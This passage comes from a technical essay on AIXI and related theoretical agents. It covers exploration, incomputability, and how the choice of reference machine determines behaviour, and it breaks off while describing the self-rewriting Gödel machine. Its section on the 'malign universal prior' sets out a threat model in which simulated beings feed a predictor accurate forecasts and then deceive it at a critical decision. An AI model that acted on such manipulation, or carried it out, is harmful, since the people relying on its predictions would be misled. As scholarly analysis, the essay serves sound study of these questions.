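- b first: 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6

AIXI now presses a first, although a is the worse button for a single press. The equation has no term for exploration. Pressing a is worthwhile because it reveals which hypothesis is true early enough for AIXI to use the answer.

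But AIXI does not always explore. With 100 presses to go, it tries a first only if the weight of Live is above about 0.0043. If the program for Live is eight bits longer than the program for Dead, the weight of Live is 1/257, or about 0.0039, so AIXI presses b a hundred times. Both hypotheses correctly predict a reward of 0.3 each time, so their weights never change. If Live is true, AIXI gets 0.7 less than it could on every press and receives no evidence of this.

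### What the theorems guarantee

AIXI's main convergence theorem is about predicting the results of its own behaviour. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and its value is the expected discounted reward from the present onwards. When any policy acts in any computable environment, the value that the mixture assigns to the policy converges to the policy's true value with probability 1. This result covers AIXI's own policy, and Hutter proved an early version of it.

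The theorem does not cover actions that AIXI never takes. In the last version of the button example, AIXI's estimate for pressing b is right from the start, but its estimate for pressing a stays wrong for the whole game. AIXI can therefore learn to predict the rewards it receives very accurately while missing much larger rewards from actions it never takes.

This failure is not specific to AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no policy that never chooses at random is sure to end up less than 1/4 below the best achievable value in every environment, with values scaled from 0 to 1.

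In 2002, Hutter proved a more encouraging result for narrower classes of environments. If some policy can learn to act optimally from a given stream of experience, whichever environment in the class produced it, then so can an agent defined like AIXI but with a mixture over that class. The experience may come from another agent's actions. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that the condition fails for the full class of computable environments when AIXI learns only from its own experience.

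Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This does not distinguish AIXI from other policies, because every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. We can then write a program for an environment that reproduces this history and afterwards gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and 0 forever otherwise, so the rival does worse there.

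According to Genewein and colleagues, no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when we average over all computable environments with the universal weights, though AIXI doesn't achieve the highest reward in every environment. The claim about the average is true almost by definition, since AIXI is the policy that maximises it.

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence in 2007. The Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy π is

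Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ,

where V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If we treat the 3 and 5 bits of the original button example as complexities and allow one press, pressing a scores 2^(−3) × 1 = 0.125. Pressing b scores 0.3 × (2^(−3) + 2^(−5)), or about 0.047. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Nobody can compute the score exactly, and it depends on the reference machine, which sets the complexities.

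### Why no program can compute AIXI

A program can approach the mixture ξ from below, much as it can approach Kolmogorov complexity from above. It runs all the candidate programs and adds 2^(−l(p)) to its total whenever one of them, p, prints the given percepts. In both cases, nobody can tell how close the estimate is to the true value.

Leike and Hutter give a short proof that no program computes Solomonoff's M exactly. If one did, we could write another program that repeatedly uses it to find the more likely next bit and prints the opposite. M would give each bit of the resulting sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so the weight M gives the first t bits would be at most 2^(−t), which shrinks towards zero. But this is a contradiction, because a fixed program generates the sequence, so its weight can never fall below a fixed positive number.

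A similar proof shows that AIXI is incomputable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, suppose that a program computes AIXI's actions, and build an environment around it. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do, and a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation. AIXI never deviates, because the program computes its actions, so by the convergence theorem its estimate of its own future reward falls towards 0. But this environment is computable and agrees with the whole history, so it keeps at least its initial weight w in the mixture, and deviating always has a value of at least w. Once AIXI's estimate for its own policy drops below w, AIXI must deviate under its own equation, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

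The proof works for every reference machine. It also implies that no outside observer can have a program that predicts AIXI's next action after every history, because that program would compute AIXI.

### Levels of incomputability

Some incomputable problems are further from being computable than others. The closest are the limit computable ones, where a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer. Kolmogorov complexity and the halting problem are both limit computable. For the halting problem, we guess that a given program never halts, run it, and change the guess if it stops.

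A harder question is whether a program halts on every input. No ordinary guessing procedure settles on the right answer for all programs, but one with a halting oracle can. This is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether an ordinary program halts on a given input. We guess "yes" and go through the inputs, changing the guess to "no" if the oracle shows that the program runs forever on one of them. Questions like this are one level above the limit computable ones. The next level requires an oracle that answers the halting question for computers that already have a halting oracle, and the levels continue without end. Logicians call this ranking the arithmetical hierarchy.

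Leike and Hutter argue that a theoretical ideal for agents should at least be limit computable, because no ordinary program can approach anything less computable. They worked out how computable several versions of AIXI are. The table shows levels of computability that are sufficient for finding the best action, and for following a policy whose value is always within a small margin ε of the best.

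| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | One level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, counting all rewards | One level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, counting only histories that never end | Two levels above limit computable | One level above limit computable |

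The top row assumes that the environment always returns another percept and that the discount is computable. An agent that knows the environment can then use an ordinary program to plan to within any chosen margin of the optimum, so most of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment.

The bottom row is Hutter's original infinite-horizon definition, which ignores rewards received in histories where the environment eventually stops responding. Leike and Hutter state that AIXI is not limit computable, but they prove this only for the bottom row, using a specially built reference machine. On that machine, even the nearly optimal version is not limit computable. For the two middle rows, they prove that AIXI is incomputable but do not rule out that it is limit computable.

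Exact optimality tends to require an extra level because of ties. Suppose a program's estimates of the values of two actions both converge to 0.5. If the program always names the action with the higher current estimate, it may switch between them forever. If the true values differed, even slightly, the switching would eventually stop. But no finite amount of computation can determine whether the values are equal or only very close. Leike and Hutter construct particular environments in which detecting ties is this hard, but they do not show that it is equally hard for AIXI's own mixture.

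A program can avoid the problem by accepting a small loss. It keeps its current choice until another action's estimate is ahead by more than a set margin. Since the estimates converge, the program eventually stops switching. The margin can shrink over time so that the loss disappears in the long run. This makes exact optimality a less serious obstacle, since few people would care about the difference between two almost equally good actions.

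Although such guesses eventually settle, a nearly optimal action can be impossible to compute. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine on which choosing one would solve the halting problem. The machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally until a certain signal appears, and the signal encodes a program. One action then yields a reward of 1/2 forever. The other yields a reward of 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The two actions differ in value by at least 1/8, so any policy within 1/9 of the optimal value must choose the better one.

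### Holding the equation and wanting the next action

Someone with the full specification of AIXI can look for its next action by running a program that prints a series of guesses. For the versions in the middle rows of the table, the guesses can settle on a nearly optimal action, but the program gives no error bounds and doesn't indicate when the guesses have stopped changing.

The button example shows how the approximation can recommend the wrong action. Suppose that, in the version where Live has the 3-bit program, this program needs a trillion steps to compute its first reward, while the program for Dead answers at once. At first only Dead contributes to the estimates, so the approximation recommends b. After a trillion steps the output from Live arrives, and the recommendation changes to a. Someone who stopped after a billion steps would have the wrong action and no reason to suspect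 it. Two trillion steps would be enough to get the right action, but only because this example has no third program that could change the recommendation later.

Predicting Levin search took a lot of computation, but a forecaster could always run a copy and wait. No one can run a copy of AIXI, because it exists only as a definition. A forecaster can only reason about the equation, as we did by hand for the buttons. That worked because we knew every program in the mixture and what each would print. Knowing this for every program in the full mixture would require solving the halting problem.

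### AIXItl: limits on length and time

Hutter's 2000 paper on AIXI also describes a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Each program is a complete candidate agent. In every cycle, it outputs an action and its own estimate of the reward it will achieve.

A candidate could win by printing an enormous number as its estimate of its own value. AIXItl prevents this with a proof search much like the one in Hutter's fastest algorithm. Before the first cycle, it goes through all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the candidates it can prove never overestimate their own value, as measured by the universal mixture. In each cycle it runs the remaining candidates, up to 2^l of them, and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate, so different candidates may win in different cycles.

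AIXItl takes about t × 2^l steps per cycle, and its initial proof search takes time exponential in the length of the proofs. With l = 100 bits, which is less than 13 bytes of program, it could have about 10^30 candidates to run in every cycle. AIXItl is an ordinary program with a predictable running time, so a forecaster could find its next action by running it, but only in principle.

Hutter proved that in every cycle AIXItl's provable estimate is at least as high as that of any other agent within the same limits on length, time and proof. This does not make AIXItl optimal in the way AIXI is, because an agent can be very good without having a short proof that justifies a high estimate. AIXItl would pass over such an agent in favour of a worse one whose higher estimate has a short enough proof.

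### The Monte Carlo version of 2011

In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues published a version of AIXI that ran on ordinary computers, now usually called MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces the two parts of the equation that need the most computation.

MC-AIXI-CTW replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, a method from data compression. The hypotheses are trees that predict each bit from the bits just before it, up to a maximum depth. A tree may look further back in some situations than in others. The method computes an exact weighted mixture over all such trees, and the time for each update grows in proportion to the depth. MC-AIXI-CTW also replaces the full calculation over all futures with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some possible futures, concentrates on the promising actions, and averages the rewards.

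The program started without the rules and learned noughts and crosses, a three-card game called Kuhn poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. This was the first good evidence that a scaled-down version of AIXI could learn several different games without changes to its basic method. The games were small, though, and Genewein and colleagues observe that AIXI's theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

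The guarantees only partly carry over. If one of the trees correctly describes the environment, the model's average prediction error along the agent's own path shrinks to zero, but this isn't guaranteed when the next percept depends on something further back than the maximum depth. Planning is close to optimal only with enough samples. A forecaster can reproduce the agent's moves by running the program if the specification includes the random numbers used in the search.

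A speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs, also makes the mixture computable. One version divides the weight 2^(−l(p)) by the program's running time, the same trade-off between length and time as in Levin's Kt. If an agent with this prior doesn't look too far ahead, it learns to predict its own rewards, on average over time, in environments whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time. This is a weaker form of AIXI's convergence theorem, for a smaller class of environments. Genewein and colleagues still consider such agents impractical. They suggest that training large language models on internet text may roughly approximate universal prediction, to which a developer could add planning, but they call the argument incomplete.

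### The model-free agent of 2026

AIXI and the agents derived from it plan with a model of the environment. Kim and Lee introduced AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that does not use one. For each available action, AIQI predicts the total discounted reward it would collect over the next H cycles if it took that action and then continued as usual. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

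AIQI predicts with a mixture of hypotheses, as AIXI does, but its hypotheses are about the agent's future rewards rather than the environment. Because the reward total for each action becomes known only H cycles later, AIQI uses N predictors in rotation. Each works with a copy of the history that includes the reward totals only at every Nth cycle, so the totals it needs are always available.

AIQI's predictions become accurate for its current behaviour. Choosing the action with the best prediction then improves that behaviour, the predictions adjust to the change, and the process repeats. Kim and Lee prove that, in every environment that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, AIQI with suitable settings has a value that, with probability 1, eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best achievable value. For ε = 0.1 and a discount of 0.9 per cycle, their conditions allow at most one random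 action in 1,000 and require at least 1,000 distinct reward levels. H comes to 66 cycles and N to at least 104.

In one way this result is stronger than any for AIXI, which by the 2011 theorem cannot come this close in every environment. That theorem does not apply to AIQI because AIQI occasionally acts at random. In the button example, it would eventually press a and discover that Live was true.

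The theorem also doesn't account for the harm that random actions can do, because it always compares AIQI with the best result available from the current position. If a random action leads into a state where every later reward is 0, the best available value is also 0, and AIQI counts as optimal there. AIQI can therefore meet the guarantee of near-optimal behaviour in the long run even after an early and permanent disaster.

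The theorem also requires what Kim and Lee call a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses must include the correct distribution of its future rewards. That distribution depends on AIQI's own behaviour, which in turn depends on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult the device, so the agent in the theorem is not an ordinary program either. AIXI avoids this circularity because its hypotheses are only about the environment, but they exclude any environment that contains another AIXI.

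AIQI lacks one of AIXI's guarantees. Kim and Lee show that it may not learn to act optimally from another agent's experience, even where some policy can. In their example, a game lasts H moves and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the player chooses action 1 every time. A different first move gives a reward of, say, 0.2, whatever follows. If the observed player starts with action 1 but completes the sequence only one time in ten, the average reward for starting that way is 0.1. AIQI learns these averages and avoids action 1. An agent with a model of the rules could predict the reward of 1 for completing the sequence, even though the observed player rarely did so.

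Kim and Lee also tested a computable version that uses context tree weighting to predict. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on Kuhn poker, a small grid world, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays rock again after winning with it. Over eight runs of each, the new agent earned more reward for the same computing time, mainly because it doesn't simulate possible futures before each move. They had reduced MC-AIXI-CTW's search on the grid world to save time, and they note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

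The theorem gives a strong guarantee for a form of AIQI that nobody can run. It does not cover the version that was tested, although the results were encouraging. In the poker game, for example, that version looked two cycles ahead, distinguished nine reward levels and set N equal to H, whereas the proof requires N to be larger than H.

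## How the choice of reference machine decides what AIXI does

AIXI's equation weights each environment by the length of its program, which depends on the reference machine. The equation therefore doesn't determine any of AIXI's actions until we choose a reference machine.

In the button example, the program for Live, under which button a gives a reward of 1, was 3 bits long. The program for Dead, under which a gives no reward, was 5 bits long. Button b gave a reward of 0.3 under both. Suppose we switch to a reference machine that lacks an instruction used by the Live program, so that the Live program grows by 4 bits while the Dead program stays the same length. The weights of Live and Dead change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8. If AIXI plans only one press ahead, it now presses b. Both programs predict the reward of 0.3, so the weights stay the same and AIXI keeps pressing b. On the original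 machine, it would have pressed a on its first turn.

When AIXI plans over two presses, it tries a first even with these weights, as the earlier calculation showed. But if the Live program is one bit longer, its weight falls to 1/9. Starting with a is then worth only about 0.49, against 0.6 for b, so AIXI chooses b instead. All of these agents are AIXI, and someone who knew the equation, the hypotheses and the rewards, but not the reference machine, could not say which button any of them would press.

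The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine can change a string's Kolmogorov complexity. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that there is no such limit for AIXI's behaviour, by constructing universal machines on which AIXI behaves absurdly.

### The indifference prior

The first construction is for an AIXI with a fixed lifetime of m cycles and two possible actions. The new machine reads the first m bits of every program as a mask and runs the rest as an ordinary program. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before the environment receives it.

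Every ordinary program now has 2^m versions of equal length, one for each mask. With a lifetime of one press, the Live program has one version in which a gives a reward of 1 and b gives 0.3, and another in which these rewards are swapped. Averaged over a program's two versions, each button is worth 0.65 under Live and 0.15 under Dead. With the original weights of 0.8 for Live and 0.2 for Dead, both buttons are worth 0.55.

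The same cancellation happens for any m, because the masks turn each sequence of actions into every possible sequence equally often. All policies then have the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machine is unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the result fails if we extend AIXI's lifetime without changing the machine to match.

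### The dogmatic prior

The second construction can make AIXI follow almost any policy. It starts with a computable policy, such as always pressing b, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. It then adds a hypothesis ν, under which the world behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy, but every reward is 0 forever after the first departure. The new prior gives weight 1/2 to ν and ε/2 to ξ, where ε is a small number chosen in advance. Every computable environment still has a weight above zero, so the new prior is a universal mixture, and some universal machine produces it.

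With ε = 0.1, the weights of ν and ξ are 0.5 and 0.05, or 0.909 and 0.091 after rescaling them to sum to 1. While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights, and ν still has a weight of 0.909 after a million cycles.

With values scaled from 0 to 1, departing from the policy has a value of 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its overall value is at most 0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 = 0.091. Following the policy has the same expected value under ν as under ξ, so that is also its overall value. As long as this is more than 0.1, following the policy is the only optimal action. Button b gives a reward of 0.3, so an AIXI with this prior would never try a, even if it planned a thousand presses ahead.

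Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing gets half of them right. They note that AIXI does learn to predict well if it plans only one cycle ahead. It comes to expect almost no reward from the policy on cycles where the policy is about to be wrong, so it has little to lose by departing from it.

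An AIXI with a finite lifetime has only finitely many possible histories, so we can choose an ε smaller than the value ξ gives the policy after each of them. AIXI will then never depart from the policy. This works for any deterministic policy, because a finite table of actions is always computable. Every such policy is therefore AIXI's policy on some reference machine, at least for the histories the policy can lead to. Someone who knows only that an agent is AIXI with a finite lifetime can't rule out any course of behaviour.

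With an unlimited lifetime, the result is slightly weaker. For any computable policy and any margin, there is a machine on which AIXI's total discounted reward is within that margin of the policy's reward in every environment.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Legg–Hutter intelligence also depends on the reference machine, which determines how much weight each environment gets. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the test uses another machine's weights.

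We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the reference machine used to score it. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0 forever after AIXI's first action and 1 forever after any other first action. If the machine gives this environment a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while policies that start with a different action score at least 0.99. Conversely, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as we like.

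Every policy is Pareto optimal whatever the reference machine, so Pareto optimality can't distinguish AIXI from other policies. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and challenged Hutter's expectation that it would prove universally optimal.

Genewein and colleagues maintain that the universal prior is not an arbitrary choice, because algorithmic information theory provides reasons from first principles to give simple environments more weight. But those reasons don't determine which machine should be used to measure simplicity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which uses the same prior, acknowledges that it replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding.

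### The Gödel prior

Leike's thesis adds a third construction, aimed at AIXItl, the computable version that runs only candidate programs it can prove never overestimate their own value. Leike's machine works like an ordinary one, but in each cycle it also spends some steps looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If it found one, it would output a claimed value of 2. True values never exceed 1, so every candidate would then count as overestimating.

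If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine's outputs are the same as the ordinary machine's. But any proof that a candidate never overestimates would also prove that the search never succeeds, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. So if AIXItl uses Peano arithmetic for its proofs, it approves no candidates, however generous its limits on length, time and proof, and it never acts because it has nothing to run.

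In this failure, unlike the other two, every program keeps its length and output, so AIXI would behave as before. Only the machine's definition has changed, but this stops AIXItl, which has to prove things from that definition. Stronger axioms would let AIXItl work again, but the same kind of redefinition would stop it under any formal system that can't prove its own consistency.

### Why prediction survives a change of machine

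A predictor's early predictions also depend on its reference machine. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers a string of ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones. In a "gruesome" language with different basic instructions, the second program is shorter, so a predictor that uses this language may expect a one next.

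The choice of reference machine can do only limited damage to a predictor, however. If the next bit is a zero, it rules out the program that predicted a one, whatever the predictor itself predicted. A predictor can make at most as many mistakes as there are bits in the shortest program for the sequence, so if translating programs to a new machine adds 4 bits, a limit of 100 mistakes rises to 104.

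AIXI has no such protection, because it observes only the results of the actions it takes. The hypothesis ν in the dogmatic prior is wrong about what happens after a departure, but it predicts everything AIXI observes as well as ξ does. AIXI's convergence theorem still holds on this machine, but it covers only the rewards AIXI gets from its own behaviour.

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), algorithmic information theorists customarily count only theorems that are true for every universal machine. By that standard, AIXI's convergence theorem is a real prediction about AIXI, but a statement about which button it will press is not.

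Even for prediction, the constants can be large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies predictors trained to imitate Solomonoff's. Changing the machine preserves the form of the paper's average-case guarantee, but if the complexities on the two machines differ by up to c bits, the weights can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a million for ten bits.

Neth argues that Solomonoff predictors on different machines come to agree as data accumulate, but they are incomputable, and computable approximations to them do not always come to agree. So someone who appeals to convergence to answer the worry about the choice of machine, and to approximations to answer the worry about incomputability, is relying on two properties that may not occur together in any predictor.

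### Ruling out the bad machines

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose such contrived machines. One way to make this precise is to require that a machine be easy to translate to and from an ordinary one. The table compares the three bad machines using Leike's upper bounds, with ε = 0.1 for the dogmatic prior.

| Prior | Extra bits needed to run ordinary programs on the bad machine | What a description of the bad machine must include, besides the ordinary one |
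|---|---|---|
| Indifference | m, the lifetime in cycles | The number m |
| Dogmatic | 4 | The policy and ε |
| Gödel | 0 | The axioms of Peano arithmetic |

A limit on the extra bits needed to translate programs between machines would exclude the indifference prior for an agent with a long lifetime. If the agent lived for a million cycles, each program would need a million extra bits. The limit would not exclude a dogmatic prior that enforces a simple policy, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter also point out that the limit only shifts the problem to choosing the ordinary machine.

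In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to find a natural choice of reference machine by having universal computers emulate each other at random. A computer fed random bits will sometimes start to emulate another computer, more often if the emulation program is short. The second computer may then emulate a third, and so on. If this process settled into stable long-run frequencies, unnatural computers would be rare because they are hard to emulate. Müller proved that no stable frequencies exist for the set of all computers, and argued that the reason suggests every other attempt to find a natural choice must fail too. Restricting the process to some subset of computers can help, but then someone has to choose the subset.

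Averaging over machines doesn't avoid the arbitrary choice either, because we still have to choose how to weight the machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior on the machines and finds that the result is equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff induction as long as every universal machine is included.

We could agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes this for prediction, and argues that the specific choice matters little once everyone has settled on a suitable machine with short programs for the common constructions. For AIXI, an agreement would at least make the behaviour definite, but it would give us no reason to think the behaviour is good. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) argues instead that we should want a machine biased towards our own world. This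 seems sensible for an agent that has to do something useful, but it means that part of the agent's competence comes from what its designers already know.

I think the reply about contrivance is right about the particular constructions. A dogmatic prior is very unlikely to arise by accident, since it has to give half the weight to one strange hypothesis. But the button example needed no such hypothesis. A difference of 4 or 5 bits, which is common between ordinary programming languages, decided whether AIXI ever tried the better button.

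### Adding exploration

Another reply is to accept that the choice of reference machine is arbitrary and change the agent so that the choice matters less in the long run. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) behaves like AIXI until it expects to learn more than a set amount by exploring. It then explores for one effective horizon, the stretch of future containing nearly all the discounted reward. If that horizon doesn't grow too fast, BayesExp's average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever reference machine is used.

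Thompson sampling is a simpler way to explore. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to the hypothesis's current weight, acts optimally for it for a while, and then draws again. Leike proved that this agent's expected shortfall also shrinks to zero in every environment in its class, for any initial weights that are all above zero.

In the earlier example where Live had a weight of 1/257, AIXI pressed b a hundred times. A Thompson sampler that redraws before each press would eventually draw Live, press a and discover the better reward. On the dogmatic machine, about one draw in eleven picks a hypothesis other than ν, so the agent eventually departs from the policy. If the rewards don't stop, that rules out ν.

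These guarantees include no time limit. In the example with Live at 1/257, the Thompson sampler still has about a two-in-three chance of pressing b a hundred times in a row, as AIXI does. A forecaster can use the theorem to predict the agent's eventual behaviour, but the agent's early actions still depend on the reference machine.

Exploration can also lose a lot of reward. Leike describes a choice among slot machines, one of which is known to pay slightly less than 1. Exactly one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With 100 unknown machines, a known payment of 0.99 and 100 plays, always playing the known machine earns 1 less than always playing the best one. Thompson sampling earns about 50 less, because it tries the unknown machines one by one.

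Traps are a more serious problem. An agent that must do well in every environment has to test every threat, because defying it might bring a large reward. If the threat in the dogmatic prior were true, the Thompson sampler would trigger it and earn nothing from then on, while the dogmatic AIXI would be right to obey. As with AIQI's guarantee, the sampler would still be optimal in the theorem's sense after falling into the trap.

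The guarantees mean more where agents can recover from mistakes. Leike shows that in such environments, with a suitable discount, Thompson sampling's loss of reward per cycle, compared with following the best policy from the start, shrinks to zero. Hutter had earlier studied an agent defined like AIXI, except that its mixture includes only environments that have finitely many states and always allow a return to any of them. He proved that this agent learns to act optimally under any prior if its horizon keeps growing, but a dogmatic prior can still trap it if its horizon is bounded.

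### The argument that the prior is malign

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the universal prior may contain harmful hypotheses even if nobody tampers with the reference machine. The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a short program can simulate an entire universe, including any intelligent beings that evolve there. Those beings might try to steer the predictions of anyone who uses the prior.

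Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the steps:

- Some short programs simulate universes in which beings with goals evolve. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough, partly because programs for the Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules, can be as short as 6 bytes in some languages.
- Some of these beings work out that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior, and want to influence the decisions that depend on it.
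- They find a place in their universe that a short program might read as its output, and write there the observations that such a predictor would be receiving.
- They predict correctly until an important decision comes up, and then write whatever would lead to the outcome they want.

Xu argues that a program which predicts well and then switches needs no extra code for the switch, because the switch follows from the beings' own plans. This is a reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one which just predicts well.

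The hypothesis still has to compete with a program that describes our world directly. That program must specify the laws of physics and also where in the universe the predictor's sensors are, which could take many bits. The beings would aim at important decision-makers, so their hypothesis might specify that location in fewer bits. They could also concentrate on predictors whose reference machine gives the beings' universe a short program. Xu guesses that between one machine in a million and one in a billion would qualify, which would give their hypothesis an advantage of 20 to 30 bits. Xu acknowledges that these figures are speculative.

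In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter dispute the comparison of lengths. Whatever distribution of important worlds the beings choose from, a program could sample from it directly, without the beings. Like the direct program, the beings have to find the right location, so they gain no advantage there. If including them takes 20 extra bits, their hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the direct one.

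This looks like the strongest objection, but it works only if a short program can pick out important worlds without simulating anyone who cares about them. Nobody has written either program, so we don't know which is shorter.

Another objection, raised in the discussion of *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), is that the beings would have to understand the prior well enough to manipulate it with less computing power than it takes to use it. One reply in that discussion is that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

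Solomonoff's error bound also limits the beings' influence. If an honest program of K bits exists, they can cause at most K wrong predictions, and each one eliminates the program that made it. But they might need only one, at a critical moment. And if the prediction is about an option that people then reject, no observation will ever correct it.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes originally dismissing the argument on the grounds that if the universal prior gives serious weight to being in a simulation, then so should we, and there is no attack. Conversations at a conference on agent foundations, particularly with Sam Eisenstat, changed this view. Solomonoff's prior does not include the fact that the predictor runs on a computer inside the world. Under that prior, the predictor's observations could equally come from inside a star, so explaining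 why they come from a robot's sensors takes extra bits. We wouldn't find this surprising, because we know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it. The hypothesis that the observations come from simulators who care only about decision-makers would explain it with almost no extra bits.

Wyeth now thinks the argument is not obviously flawed, but still lists many obstacles. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. The hypothesis that they interfere would also lose weight each time an important moment passed without interference. Wyeth expects a predictor to learn eventually that nobody is interfering, though this could take many years.

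Others think the problem extends beyond Solomonoff's prior. In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy attributes it to the combination of hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations, a preference for simple explanations, and enough reasoning power to work out what simulators would want. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) uses the example of an oracle that concludes it is probably in a simulation and changes its forecasts to match. As a remedy, it suggests weighting each possibility by how much the decision matters there, since a decision in a short simulation affects far less than the same decision in the real world.

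Xu considers two changes to the prior. A speed prior would penalise universes that take a long time to produce intelligent life, although those that produce it quickly might remain. Choosing the reference machine at random, using details of history that are hard to simulate, would stop the beings from targeting it, unless they could reproduce those details or coordinate with each other.

The construction behind the dogmatic prior shows that whether the universal prior is malign depends on the reference machine. We can build a universal machine that gives half the weight to a universe of scheming simulators, or one that gives half to the true laws of physics and the location of our sensors. We don't know what happens on the machines people would actually choose. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, and any real robot would have to use an approximation, to which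 the argument may or may not apply.

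## The Gödel machine: code that rewrites itself after a proof

Levin search, Hutter's fastest algorithm and AIXItl each have a core that never changes, so they can't remove their constant slowdowns. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to be able to rewrite any of its software, including its core, once it has proved the change worthwhile.

### Solver, searcher and axioms

A Gödel machine has a single life of T steps, and T may be unknown at the start. In each step, the hardware performs one elementary operation on the memory. The memory holds the software, its working data, a clock, the latest input from the environment and the latest output. The software can overwrite everything except the parts that only the hardware can write, such as the clock and the input.

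The initial software consists of a solver and a proof searcher, running side by side. The solver deals with the environment and can be any existing program, such as a standard learning algorithm or AIXItl. The searcher looks for useful rewrites of the software. Bas Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's group who was building a Gödel machine, adds a third part in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). This is a scheduler that divides the running time between the other two, and the searcher can rewrite it as well.

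The utility function is typically the machine's expected total reward from now until the end of its life, but the designers could choose another formula, such as the worst-case total. Slow computation lowers utility because it uses up steps that could have earned reward. Even the constant-factor slowdowns that Levin search's guarantee allows therefore lower a Gödel machine's utility.

The searcher reasons from six groups of axioms, which the designers write into the initial software.

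| Axioms | What they state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | The instruction pointer goes up by 1 unless there is a jump |
| Reward | What computing and acting cost, and what inputs are worth | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are 11 |
| Environment | What the designers know about how inputs depend on outputs | Some unknown computable process produces the inputs |
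| Uncertainty and strings | Standard mathematics | The rules of arithmetic and probability |
| Initial state | The contents of the memory at step 1, including all the software | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The quantity to maximise | Expected total reward |

### Six instructions for building proofs

The searcher does not list proofs one by one, as Hutter's algorithm does. It runs short programs that write proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, and shares out time among them as Levin search does. This helps with long, repetitive proofs, because a short program can often generate them. Proof techniques can do ordinary calculations in a scratch area of the memory, but they need six special instructions to build a proof and act on it:

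- *get-axiom* adds an axiom to the proof.
- *apply-rule* derives a new theorem from two earlier ones, and stops the proof technique if the rule doesn't apply.
- *delete-theorem* removes a theorem to free memory.
- *state2theorem* reads part of the memory and adds a theorem stating what it contained at a particular step.
- *set-switchprog* selects a program in the scratch area as the candidate rewrite, called switchprog.
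- *check* tests whether the last theorem in the proof justifies running switchprog.

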